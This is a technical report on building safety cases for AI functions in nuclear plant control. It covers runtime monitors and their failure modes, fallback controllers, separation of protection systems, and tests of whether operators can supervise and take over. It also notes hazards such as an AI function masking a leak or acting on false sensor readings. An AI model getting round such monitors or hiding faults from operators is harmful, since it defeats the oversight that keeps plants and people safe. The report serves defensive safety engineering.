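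On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. In March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling on the control column. Designers can apply the same lessons to an AI function for a reactor. A 5 per cent limit on changes to feedwater flow should apply to the total change from the operators' setting, because if it applied to each command, ten commands could cut the flow by half. When two sensors disagree, comparing them does not show which one is wrong, so the function needs either a third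 sensor or a safe way to switch off.

### Three kinds of monitor

Adelard divides runtime monitors into environment, health and behaviour monitors. The examples in the table are for an AI function that lowers power when a feedwater pump deteriorates.

| Monitor | What it checks | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether plant conditions and inputs are within the permitted range | Switch the function off below 70 per cent power | Each input can be in range while the combination is unfamiliar |
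| Health | Signs inside the model that it is uncertain | Switch the function off if tiny changes in the readings change its answer | The monitor usually depends on the model and can share its errors |
| Behaviour | Whether the model's outputs stay within set bounds | Reject any command to raise power | A wrong command within the bounds gets through |

Simple range checks cannot detect every unfamiliar combination of inputs, so researchers are developing detectors that learn from training data which inputs are familiar. Because they learn this from data, these detectors share many of the weaknesses of the model they monitor. They also assume that the plant will produce data with the same distribution as the training data, and some make the main model less accurate. Adelard advises against relying heavily on them. It wants developers to make models more robust to unfamiliar inputs, and analysts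 to work out in detail what would happen if such inputs reached the model undetected.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by choosing a narrower range that ordinary equipment can check. A condition such as "power between 70 and 100 per cent, with both pumps running" is much easier to verify than "conditions similar to the training data". Designers could even restrict the model to inputs they have already tested, but then it could not generalise to new cases, which is a main reason for using machine learning.

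Health monitors often use a confidence value. A developer can train the model to produce this value, derive it from the strength of the model's output, or estimate it by testing whether similar inputs give similar answers. Adelard warns that the value is at best an approximation and advises against treating it as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation. For example, the pump-fault classifier described earlier could assign a confidence of 0.99 to one of its six pump faults when the real problem is a leaking heat-exchanger tube.

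Behaviour monitors are easier to justify because they only have to detect commands that are unacceptable whatever the cause of the anomaly, without working out the correct response. A monitor should also fail safe, so that the AI function loses control of the equipment if the monitor loses power.

### The safe region, the effective region and the operating envelope

Monitors need boundaries to check against, and Adelard defines these using two regions of plant conditions. In the safe region, hazard analysis has determined that the system containing the AI remains safe. In the effective region, specifications and tests indicate that the AI works well. The operating envelope should lie inside both regions.

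For example, hazard analysis might show that the power-reducing function is safe between 30 and 100 per cent power, while its supplier has tested it only between 60 and 100 per cent. The envelope could then be 70 to 100 per cent. If power fell to 65 per cent, the function would be outside its envelope but still safe and probably effective. Adelard would allow a system in that position to recover without intervention. A simpler rule is to switch the function off at 70 per cent. At 50 per cent the function is still safe, but nobody knows whether it works, so a monitor should switch it off. Below 30 per cent, its commands could endanger the plant.

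The effective region is much harder to establish than this example suggests, because it may contain holes that testing has not found. The safe region therefore has to include the consequences of ineffective commands.

### Falling back to a simple controller

A monitor that blocks the AI needs something to take its place. Grosvenor and colleagues base their approach on the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable but unverified controller runs the equipment until the system approaches the edge of its safe envelope, when a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller. The rule can be written as:

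use u_AI if f(x, u_AI) is in R; otherwise use u_fallback

Here x is the current state of the plant, u_AI is the AI's command, and f predicts the state that would follow. R is the set of states from which the fallback controller can still keep the plant within its limits. R is smaller than the set of all states within those limits, because the fallback takes time to work.

In the example of the failed feedwater pump, the power reduction has to begin within 15 seconds, while 18 of the 24 seconds' worth of water remain. Suppose an AI function first looks for a gentler response while power stays at 100 per cent. If the monitor takes 5 seconds to confirm a problem and switch controllers, it must start when 20 seconds' worth remain, which leaves the AI only 10 seconds. A monitor that waited until the water approached the trip setpoint would switch too late to prevent the trip.

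Adelard doubts that a conventional system could do the AI's job as a backup, and expects control to pass to a person in most cases. But the fallback does not have to do the same job. It can reduce power by a fixed amount and hold it there, which lowers output but gives the operators time. After a switch to the fallback, an operator should decide when the AI gets control back. If control returned automatically, it could keep switching between the two controllers near the edge of R.

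### Keeping protection separate from control

Limiters, monitors and fallback controllers often run on the plant's ordinary control system, so the safety case can claim only a modest reduction in risk from them. In the process industries, engineers may claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk from a control system used as a protective layer, according to the consultancy Kenexis. The main defence is a protection system that the AI cannot block, delay, reset or reconfigure.

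The General Design Criteria require the control and protection systems to be separate enough that a complete protection system remains after any single control component fails or a protection component shared by both systems is lost. The main American standard, IEEE 603, also requires that credible failures in other systems not prevent a safety system from doing its job, and that a protective action, once started, continue to completion. DOE's *Instrument And Control Systems*, guidance from 1996 that does not cover power reactors, likewise recommends that control functions be unable to stop or impede safety functions once they have started. When the control and protection systems can both command the same valve, designers usually add a priority circuit so that the protection command overrides the control command.

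NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) proposed adding the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 to rules that used the 1991 edition. The newer edition has a clause on common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several components. The nearest international equivalents come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 60709 covers separation, IEC 61226 ranks functions by their importance to safety, and IEC 60880 covers software for the most important ones. NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025) describes these standards as generally consistent with the American ones but does not accept them as a way to comply.

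The draft also explains that a predictable and repeatable safety system must always produce the same outputs from the same inputs, with timing known in advance. A trained model that no longer learns can usually meet that test, but its outputs can still be wrong.

Sharing a sensor between the control and protection systems can undo their separation. Suppose a plant has three pressure channels, trips the reactor when at least two indicate an unsafe pressure, and also uses one channel for control. If that channel fails, the control system may respond to its false reading by pushing the plant towards a limit, while the protection system is left with only two working channels. If a second channel fails, the remaining one cannot trip the reactor alone. With four channels, two would remain and could still trip it. IEEE 279, the forerunner of IEEE 603, required plants that share sensors in this way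 to withstand the second failure.

A learned model makes this problem worse because it may use every available sensor. If all four pressure channels have the same calibration error, the AI function can act on the false reading while the protection system cannot detect the actual pressure. Designers can guard against this with a trip based on a different physical quantity, such as temperature.

Power supplies and networks create similar links. If the AI and its monitor share a power supply, its failure can disable both. At Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama in August 2006, heavy traffic on a plant network stopped the controllers of both recirculation pumps from responding, and operators had to trip the reactor by hand. The NRC's draft guide calls for communications designed so that faults cannot spread between systems of different safety classes, and IAEA's *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems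 for Nuclear Power Plants* gives special attention to data that a higher-class system receives from a lower-class one. Some suppliers sell control and safety functions as one integrated product. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) aims to help buyers recognise where that integration weakens separation.

An AI function with separate electronics can still weaken protection through its effects on the plant. It could drain a tank that emergency cooling needs, or hide a growing leak by adding water. Reviewers therefore have to trace shared water, valves and pipes as well as cables.

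NRC guidance accepts that most research reactors and other non-power facilities can pose an acceptably small risk without separating reactor protection from other systems, so a successful trial at such a reactor does not show that the same architecture would meet a power plant's requirements. A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants depart from the General Design Criteria without an exemption.

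### Security as a design requirement

Separation also helps with cyber security. The NRC's draft guide cites a hardware device that passes data in only one direction as an acceptable way to block unauthorised electronic access to safety systems. An advisory AI can be placed entirely behind such a link because it only receives data. An AI function that acts on the plant also needs a path back to the equipment. This path should lead only to the limiter, carry only the few values the function needs, and have no connection to the protection system. The PUR-1 testbed used a similar arrangement.

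Plants also need to record where the training data, software and each version of the model came from. Before loading a model, the plant's equipment should check that the file is identical to the approved one. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect that demonstrating the security of AI may require new methods, because its behaviour depends on data as well as code.

### What tighter limits cost

If every output within the limits is safe, a random number generator with the same limits would also be safe. Adelard uses this comparison to show that limits can make the risk tolerable without justifying the use of the AI. The owner still has to show that the AI does better than a conventional controller, and tighter limits leave the AI less room to do better.

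In the feedwater example, the range limit also sets the largest loss of pump delivery that the function can compensate for. The rate limit in the table stays at 0.1 percentage points per second.

| Largest change in flow allowed | Time to a trip if the AI wrongly cuts the flow that far |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 20 minutes |
| 5 per cent | 8.4 minutes |
| 10 per cent | 4.8 minutes |
| 20 per cent | 3.7 minutes |

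Allowing more than about 22 per cent would bring no benefit at this rate, because if a pump suddenly lost more than that, the function could not restore the flow quickly enough to prevent a trip. A faster rate would help with large losses but would also make the function's mistakes develop faster. Designers should first set the limits according to the harm a wrong command could do, then test whether the AI still outperforms a simple rule within those limits.

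The trade-off is less severe when conventional software can check a proposed action before the plant carries it out. Adelard's example is trying a sequence of actions on a digital twin. With such a check, the AI can search widely and often be wrong, as long as the check reliably rejects bad proposals and there is time to run it.

### GURU

Grosvenor and colleagues take this approach in GURU, the November 2026 design described earlier, in which physics calculations can override a learned model's proposals. For a microreactor, the model ranks possible movements of the control drums. A second stage compares the model's predictions with live measurements and demotes its proposals if the error exceeds a threshold.

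For each proposed action, GURU would run about 100 variations of the physics calculation. These would test limits on fuel temperature, the heat pipes that cool the core, and reactivity, which measures how far the chain reaction is from holding steady. Breaking any one limit would rule out the action, however highly the learned model had ranked it. Conventional protection would then take over and a human supervisor would receive an alert. The model's confidence can be used to rank or flag proposals, but not to approve them. The model's prediction errors should grow in unfamiliar conditions, and it should then have less influence.

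The physics check is a better basis for a decision than the model's own assessment, but it can also be wrong. If a thermometer reads 50 degrees too low, all 100 calculations may start from the same false temperature. They could also miss a problem that is too rare to occur in any of them.

The team has not yet tested the complete physics gate and describes it as a research target. It has tested some of the parts:

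- The detailed physics code closely matched measurements from HTR-10, a Chinese test reactor. It calculated that each generation of neutrons would be 1.01369 times as large as the one before, compared with a measured value of 1.01310.
- A simplified controller adjusted the drums in a simulation, either to follow a power schedule or to maximise power without exceeding a temperature limit.
- An anomaly detector's score rose during each disturbance that the researchers added to microreactor data.

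GURU's rules engine, which checks actions against fixed limits, has more evidence behind it, but that evidence comes from aircraft design. Turning off the rules lowered a measure of simulation grid quality from 98 to 85 per cent, so the rules had an effect, but this doesn't show that they would keep a reactor safe.

A more relevant warning comes from the project's simulated aircraft teams, for which separation between aircraft was one goal to balance against others, not a hard limit. Further training raised the mission success rate from 56.1 to 69.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of simulations with a collision from 2.1 to 3.9 per cent. Grosvenor and colleagues conclude that separation needs to become a hard limit with an independent check.

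## Testing whether operators can supervise and take over

If the AI function in the feedwater example wrongly cut the flow as far as its limiter allowed, the reactor would trip after more than eight minutes. An operator who needs 90 seconds to respond could step in long before that, but the 90 seconds was an assumption. A safety case that relies on operators to catch an AI function's mistakes needs measurements of crews catching such mistakes, preferably crews who are used to seeing the function work correctly.

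### From suspicion to correction

Adelard divides the handling of an AI error into stages. An operator senses that something may be wrong, confirms that there is an error, and finds the cause. Someone then stops it from doing more harm, and someone changes the system so that the error does not happen again. At several points, the person who noticed the problem may have to report it to someone else who can act.

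Suppose a faulty flowmeter reads too high, so the AI function cuts the feedwater flow. The crew's response, and the way to test it, might look like this:

| Stage | What people do | What a test can record |
|---|---|---|
| Problem detection | An operator notices the steam generator level falling for no obvious reason | Time from the first visible sign to the first remark or check |
| Error detection | The crew realises that the function is cutting the flow | Time taken, and how many crews blame a pump instead |
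| Explanation | The crew traces the false reading to the flowmeter | Whether the diagnosis is correct |
| Control | An operator switches the function off and restores the flow | Time taken, and whether the plant stayed within its limits |
| Correction | Engineers replace the flowmeter and stop the function from relying on a single reading | Whether the crew's report gave engineers the information they needed |

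Crews have to notice the problem, report it, recognise the error and stop it. If they have a 95 per cent chance of success at each step, and the steps are independent, they complete all four only 81 per cent of the time.

If the plant can run steadily without the function, an operator can switch the function off and take control before looking for the cause. Designers can therefore remove diagnosis, the slowest stage, from the time-critical part of the job by providing a safe off switch.

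Some errors have no visible symptoms, and Adelard warns that people will struggle to recognise a wrong output if it is highly plausible. It also expects that people overseeing highly autonomous systems may do little more than review logs and trends, which would be too late for an error that trips the reactor in eight minutes. In such cases it suggests considering less autonomy so that operators can keep adequate control.

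### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979, the automatic equipment responded correctly, but the operators overrode it. Coolant was escaping through the stuck relief valve described earlier. About two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure automatically started two high-pressure injection pumps, which supplied about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute.

Steam was forming elsewhere in the coolant circuit and pushing water up into the pressuriser, towards the open valve. The pressuriser's water level kept rising, and the operators took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. They had learned to keep the pressuriser from filling completely, because without a cushion of steam it can no longer control the pressure. They cut the injection to less than 100 gallons a minute, and for long periods much of the core had no water around it.

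The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported in October 1979 that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the emergency cooling water running, even with the relief valve stuck open. The operators noticed a problem and acted on it, but they misdiagnosed it. They would have scored well on a test that measured only how quickly they intervened.

The 737 MAX accidents showed the opposite danger, because the pilots needed to override an automatic function and could not do so for long. A rule that always or never lets operators override automation would fail in one of these cases. The British rule against switching off a safety system that is responding correctly addresses the Three Mile Island case. An AI function outside the protection system should be easy to switch off, because nobody can guarantee that it is right.

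Operators sometimes need to reduce emergency injection. Since the Three Mile Island accident, American procedures have required them to check several conditions first, including whether the coolant is safely below its boiling point. That check would have shown the operators there that the water level was misleading. Simulator tests should include both events in which the crew should intervene and events in which it should leave the automation alone.

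### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, which tend to be difficult. Operators then get less practice, because the equipment does the routine work they used to learn from.

Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and had to correct themselves. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She worried that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations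 of operators would not have that experience.

Monitoring is also difficult in itself. Research on vigilance has shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An operator cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer works faster and uses more information than the operator can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

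Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as in the leak example. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to watch for unusual movements in the equipment they control, and to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. She supports her argument with earlier studies but does not measure how large these effects are in a modern control room.

### Measuring crews in a simulator

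A full-scope simulator reproduces the control room and calculates how the whole plant would respond to each action. Testers can introduce the same fault for several crews and compare each crew's response time with the time available. They should give more weight to the slowest crews than to the average.

Suppose eight crews face the false flowmeter reading, which would trip the reactor after 505 seconds. Seven switch the function off within three minutes, and the eighth takes seven minutes, leaving 85 seconds to spare. Eight successes out of eight are still weak evidence, because at 95 per cent confidence they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent.

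Licensed operators are scarce, so researchers sometimes start with novices. The NRC ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Tests with novices can help designers compare two displays, but they cannot show whether an experienced crew would recognise a faulty AI function.

Crews in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so they are likely to notice a fault sooner than they would on an ordinary night shift. Testers can reduce this effect by waiting well over half an hour before introducing the fault, or by hiding it in a session that the crew believes is about something else. They should include uneventful sessions to count how often crews switch off a function that is working correctly. Each crew should also face comparable events without the AI, so that testers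 can tell whether it helped.

Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method* is one example of its use with reactor operators: the authors of *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) gave it to a five-person crew from a plant where one operator controls two or more reactors. They calculated workload from six ratings out of 100:

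workload = [mental demand + physical demand + time pressure + effort + (100 − performance) + frustration] ÷ 6

The average can hide a serious problem. An operator who gives ratings of 90 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 85 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 75 for performance and 20 for frustration gets a score of about 58. That looks moderate, although the operator is close to the limit on mental demand and time pressure, which matter most in a fast event. Testers should report the six ratings separately.

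Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. In one common test, SAGAT, experimenters freeze the simulator and ask the crew questions such as whether a valve is open or whether the pressure is rising or falling. The score is the share of correct answers. However, the freeze interrupts the event, and the questions can alert the crew to something it had missed.

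Another test, SART, is given after the event. Operators rate their understanding, the demands on their attention, and their supply of information and attention. The usual score is understanding − (demand − supply). SART does not interrupt operators, but those who are confidently wrong can give themselves a high score. Tests of an AI function therefore also need objective questions or a record of the crew's diagnosis.

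### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Researchers predict a trade-off in which more automation improves performance while it works but leaves people worse off when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Linda Onnasch led in 2014. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended the analysis six years later in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

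The 2014 team ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated. They used Kendall's tau to measure whether each result rose or fell with that ranking. Tau is +1 if the result always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

| Result | Average tau |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | −0.34 |
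| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

The trade-off was steeper in six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that chooses actions. Their averages were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The team concluded that people should stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions if they may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is tentative. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts.

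Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The crews used a computerised procedure system to carry out realistic procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Their situation awareness rose with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected effects on workload or performance during a failure, and they advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex plants. They had long experience of such tests, and their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists simulator experiments on automation going back to 1997.

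Wickens and his colleagues gave several reasons why the results might differ:

- The failure in the nuclear experiment was a valve that did not close. The procedure system itself kept working, so it could help the crews deal with the valve.
- The awareness test asked operators how important various plant measurements were, not what their values were. Someone who knew the plant well could score highly without following events.
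- The experiment had eight crews in each condition, which may have been too few to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the benefit of automation with the cost of its failure.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

The first objection matters most for an AI function. The nuclear experiment gave encouraging results for crews facing a plant fault with a working aid, but the meta-analysis gives reason for concern about what happens when an aid fails. A safety case would need tests of licensed crews supervising a learned function that acts wrongly, and neither study included them. Nuclear results also vary. In 2021, Chinese researchers reported that highly automated emergency procedures helped operators perform well with less mental effort but reduced their situation awareness.

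### Showing operators what the automation is doing

An obvious remedy is to give operators a better view of the automation. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) notes that engineers use "transparency" for two opposite ideas. "Seeing-into" transparency shows operators what the automation is doing, why, and what its limits are. "Seeing-through" transparency makes the automation so unobtrusive that people feel they are working directly on the task. According to the report, Boeing deliberately chose the second approach for MCAS.

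Displays that show operators what the automation is doing do not always help. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual components, but their third experiment did not reproduce them for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. By analogy, the evidence for relying on a display is weaker for an AI that carries out a whole plan than for one with less freedom, such as one that adjusts a single valve.

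Military researchers have tested similar displays for AI agents. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed those experiments and found that the displays improved performance in some but not others, and mostly had little or no effect on workload and awareness. The displays also differed so much that a poor result might have been due to the particular display rather than the general idea.

Bye does not expect operators to see how a learned model works internally, but thinks they could see the reasons and judgement behind its conclusions. Adelard is more sceptical about explanations from current AI. It wants operators to have other information, such as the system's present state, recent changes and logs, as well as a way to return to a trusted setting. For the feedwater function, a useful display might show the flow reading it is using, the change it has made, and how much of its 5 per cent limit remains,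 all without requiring an explanation from the model.

### Operators working with AI aids

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to diagnose anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. Explanations improved performance and raised trust, confidence and self-reported situation awareness.

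The agent's accuracy affected how well people performed but had no significant effect on how much they trusted the agent. The experiment had only about ten people at each level of accuracy, so it could have missed a moderate effect on trust. Even so, the result is a warning that explanations can raise trust in an agent whether or not it is accurate.

In a later study by the same team, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft anomalies with an agent called Daphne. Daphne gave either a rough description of how likely each diagnosis was or a numerical probability with a detailed justification. Participants did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the detailed version helped most in those cases. The benefit depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

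Amazu, Baldissone and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, came closer to reactor operation by simulating the control room of a formaldehyde plant. They split 47 participants into two groups, which worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes each. Both groups had procedures on screen, and one also had an AI panel that suggested the cause of a problem, sometimes before the alarm, and the exact setting for a controller.

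The software displayed the exact setting only if it fell within a range calculated by a second, easier-to-interpret model; otherwise it showed only the range. This is a practical way to keep implausible settings from reaching operators, but it would not catch an error that both models shared.

A related study, *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, found that AI support could improve operators' performance and reduce their mental workload in a simulated control room, but that their situation awareness might fall as they came to depend on the advice. Fifteen-minute sessions cannot show how much further that dependence would grow over years of shifts.

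### Predicting situation awareness with a model

If software could tell when operators were losing track of the plant, it could warn a supervisor or change how much work the automation did. Chen, Jia and colleagues proposed a model for this in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (March 2026). Experts rated 11 factors, such as training, stress and task complexity, in 212 reports of events at Chinese plants. The team used these ratings to build a network of probabilities, then updated it with measurements of operators' skin conductance and pupil size.

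Forty-one people, 33 of them licensed operators, took part in the test, working in small teams on a simulated steam generator tube rupture that lasted about 25 minutes. The network's estimate of the chance that operators had adequate awareness fell from 0.778 to 0.762. At the four moments the paper compares, the network's estimates differed from the SAGAT scores by about 2 per cent on average.

The scores barely changed, so the network's apparent accuracy does not show that it can follow changes in awareness. If it had kept its starting value of 0.778 throughout, its average error would have been about 0.7 per cent. The paper also gives scores for four moments but describes only two pauses for SAGAT questions.

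A second part of the model, a neural network, predicted operators' SART ratings with an average error of about 14 per cent. When it predicted changes over time, its error was 16.5 per cent for the ratings and 45 per cent for the changing factors behind them. Even a perfect prediction of SART ratings could miss a crew that was confident but wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest using the model to give early warnings and adjust the division of work. It would first need to detect real losses of awareness in events and crews that were not in its training data.

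### Automation bias and under-trust

Automation bias is a tendency to let the automation's output replace one's own judgement. People may miss a problem because the system gave no alarm, or follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. This can happen even when they know the system is imperfect. Safety reviewers who use AI face the same risk, which a later section discusses.

Helping people form their own view of the situation may reduce over-reliance on AI. In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024), people who saw the context of the task relied less on bad advice and were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI went wrong, but mental demand rose. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* also found that supporting people's own judgement reduced over-reliance and matched their trust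 more closely to the AI's ability.

A control room could apply this by asking operators to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. The extra minute would be acceptable for the two-hour leak in the earlier example, but not for a pump failure that needs a response within 15 seconds. The two experiments studied people making decisions with a recommender system, so a plant would still have to test the method with its own crews.

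Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", deliberately mixing good and bad advice to keep operators alert. Bainbridge rejected a similar idea in 1983 because artificial failures would teach operators to distrust the system. Deliberate errors are better suited to training sessions, where operators can learn how the AI fails without having to doubt every message on shift.

Operators who trust automation too little waste good advice and make more work for themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. She also cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

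Reducing false alarms is the most direct way to raise operators' trust, and the 2025 experiment by Dutta and colleagues suggests that explanations can also raise it. But the aim is for operators to accept good advice and reject bad advice, so tests should count how often they do each. Suppose a simulator session includes 20 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. A crew that accepts 19 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones trusts the system too much, while a crew that accepts 9 of the correct ones and 1 of the wrong ones trusts it too little. A trust questionnaire could not show whether either crew was making good decisions.

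### Skill loss and late handover

Bainbridge proposed preserving operators' manual skill by having them control the process by hand for a short time each shift or, where that was impractical, practice on a simulator. A basic simulator can teach operators how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate responses. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training also has to cover general problem-solving. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely need to intervene, may require the most training.

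Her proposals follow from what was known about skill, but she did not test how much practice would be enough. A plant can find out by measuring how well crews perform a task by hand before it introduces the AI function, and again in later simulator sessions. Adelard also expects operators to be able to do the AI's task themselves, or with conventional tools, if they are to be responsible for its output.

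Late handover leaves operators with too little time to understand the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly takes over from automation has no such preparation. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the process.

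Keeping people involved can help with slower events. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots whose computer found and identified a target but left them to release the weapon. They responded faster to a separate monitoring task than pilots whose task was fully automated. In a small air traffic control experiment, eight people answered questions about the situation while supervising a fully automated system. The questions reduced peaks in workload after the automation failed, but did not clearly improve safety or manual control.

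Designers can also start the handover earlier. Suppose a feedwater pump gradually loses delivery, at 0.01 percentage points of full flow a second. The AI function makes up the loss, keeping the flow and water level normal, until it reaches its 5 per cent limit after 500 seconds. If it alerts the crew only then, they have about 11½ minutes before the trip, because the growing shortfall takes another 693 seconds to use up the 24 seconds' worth of spare water. An alert at half the limit would come 250 seconds sooner and give the crew nearly 16 minutes, just over the shortest time Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves to learn the state of their plant.

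## Writing the safety case

Limiters, independent trips and simulator tests each deal with part of the risk from an AI function. The owner still has to show that together they make the plant safe enough, and that using AI is a reasonable choice. The safety case sets out the argument for both so that a skeptic can check every step.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many British safety cases use a notation called claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the AI function cannot change the feedwater flow by more than 5 per cent". Evidence is something a reader can check, such as a test report, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors draw these as boxes joined by arrows, with the main claim at the top.

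An owner might write, "We tested the limiter thoroughly, so the AI function is safe." In ordinary prose, readers can miss the gap in this argument. In the notation, the test report supports only the claim that the flow cannot change by more than 5 per cent. To conclude that the function is safe, the owner also needs a side-claim, which is a claim that justifies a step in the argument. The side-claim here is that a 5 per cent change is harmless whenever the function is allowed to act. The diagram would show that nobody has supplied evidence for it.

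The notation doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and a tidy diagram can discourage questions. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that people working on the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. Safety case writers can guard against such assumptions by writing down the strongest doubt about each claim and trying to answer it.

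### The 2023 mock safety case

In 2023, ONR and the Environment Agency ran a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposal without anyone applying for approval. ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)* describes the mock safety case that Adelard wrote to start the discussion. Its main claims were:

- **Top claim:** the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
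- **Supporting claim:** the system meets its requirements, both initially and in the future.
- **Side-claim:** a system that meets these requirements is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound.
- **Support for the side-claim:** the safety, security and environmental requirements are all sufficiently defined.

The same structure would suit a conventional system, but the side-claim is harder to support for a learned model. If the requirements don't fully define abnormal behaviour, a model can meet all of them and still be unsafe. The claim about the future is also harder to support, because the model's performance depends on plant data that may change.

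The participants applied this structure to two proposals. In one, AI would help decide which parts of a plant to inspect for defects. It could act as an adviser that recommends parts for inspection, or as a supervisor that can also rule parts out, in which case nobody would inspect them. A missed defect matters much more when the AI is a supervisor, so the participants wanted a separate hazard analysis for each role.

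The other proposal was a robotic glovebox, a sealed container in which robot arms would process highly radioactive material. The most important change the participants identified was to make the container strong enough to withstand the greatest force the arms could exert in any fault. The safety case for containment would then depend much less on the AI moving the arms correctly.

Where the consequences could be significant, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency advise users to assume that the AI will fail. For the plant components most important to safety, ONR thought it would be difficult to use machine learning as a primary argument in the safety case. These findings came from two examples and are not formal regulatory positions.

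### ALARP and the conventional alternative

Britain's ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test requires an owner to take every measure that reduces risk unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction. If a second flowmeter costs £20,000 and the owner values the reduction in risk at £15,000, the owner should normally still fit it, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit.

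Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that the test does not require expressing the risk as a number. They also note that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable and still be high, so owners have to show separately that it is tolerable.

Harmless output makes the risk tolerable but does not justify using AI, as the comparison with a random number generator showed. ALARP also requires the owner to compare the AI with conventional alternatives.

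Suppose that deteriorating feedwater pumps would cause five reactor trips in ten years if nothing corrected the flow. A conventional controller prevents three of them. An AI function prevents four, but its own errors cause one. Either way, the plant has two trips, so the AI reduces trips by three compared with having no controller, but does not reduce them compared with the conventional controller.

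ONR wants this comparison to cover risks and benefits over the system's whole life, but acknowledges that there is often little real-world data on AI to support it. Incomplete requirements also make the comparison harder, because assessors can't easily count failures when nobody has fully defined correct behaviour.

### Relying on the whole system

Adelard considers it "very unlikely" that anyone could build sufficient confidence in the AI component itself. Hazard analysts usually start from what each component does with its inputs and how it can fail, but they typically know neither for a trained model. The safety case therefore has to be mainly about the larger system, made up of the model, the equipment around it and the people who supervise it.

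Bye similarly concludes from control-room research that the safety claim can rest on conventional systems if they work alongside the AI. He cites a colleague who asked whether a plant can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe.

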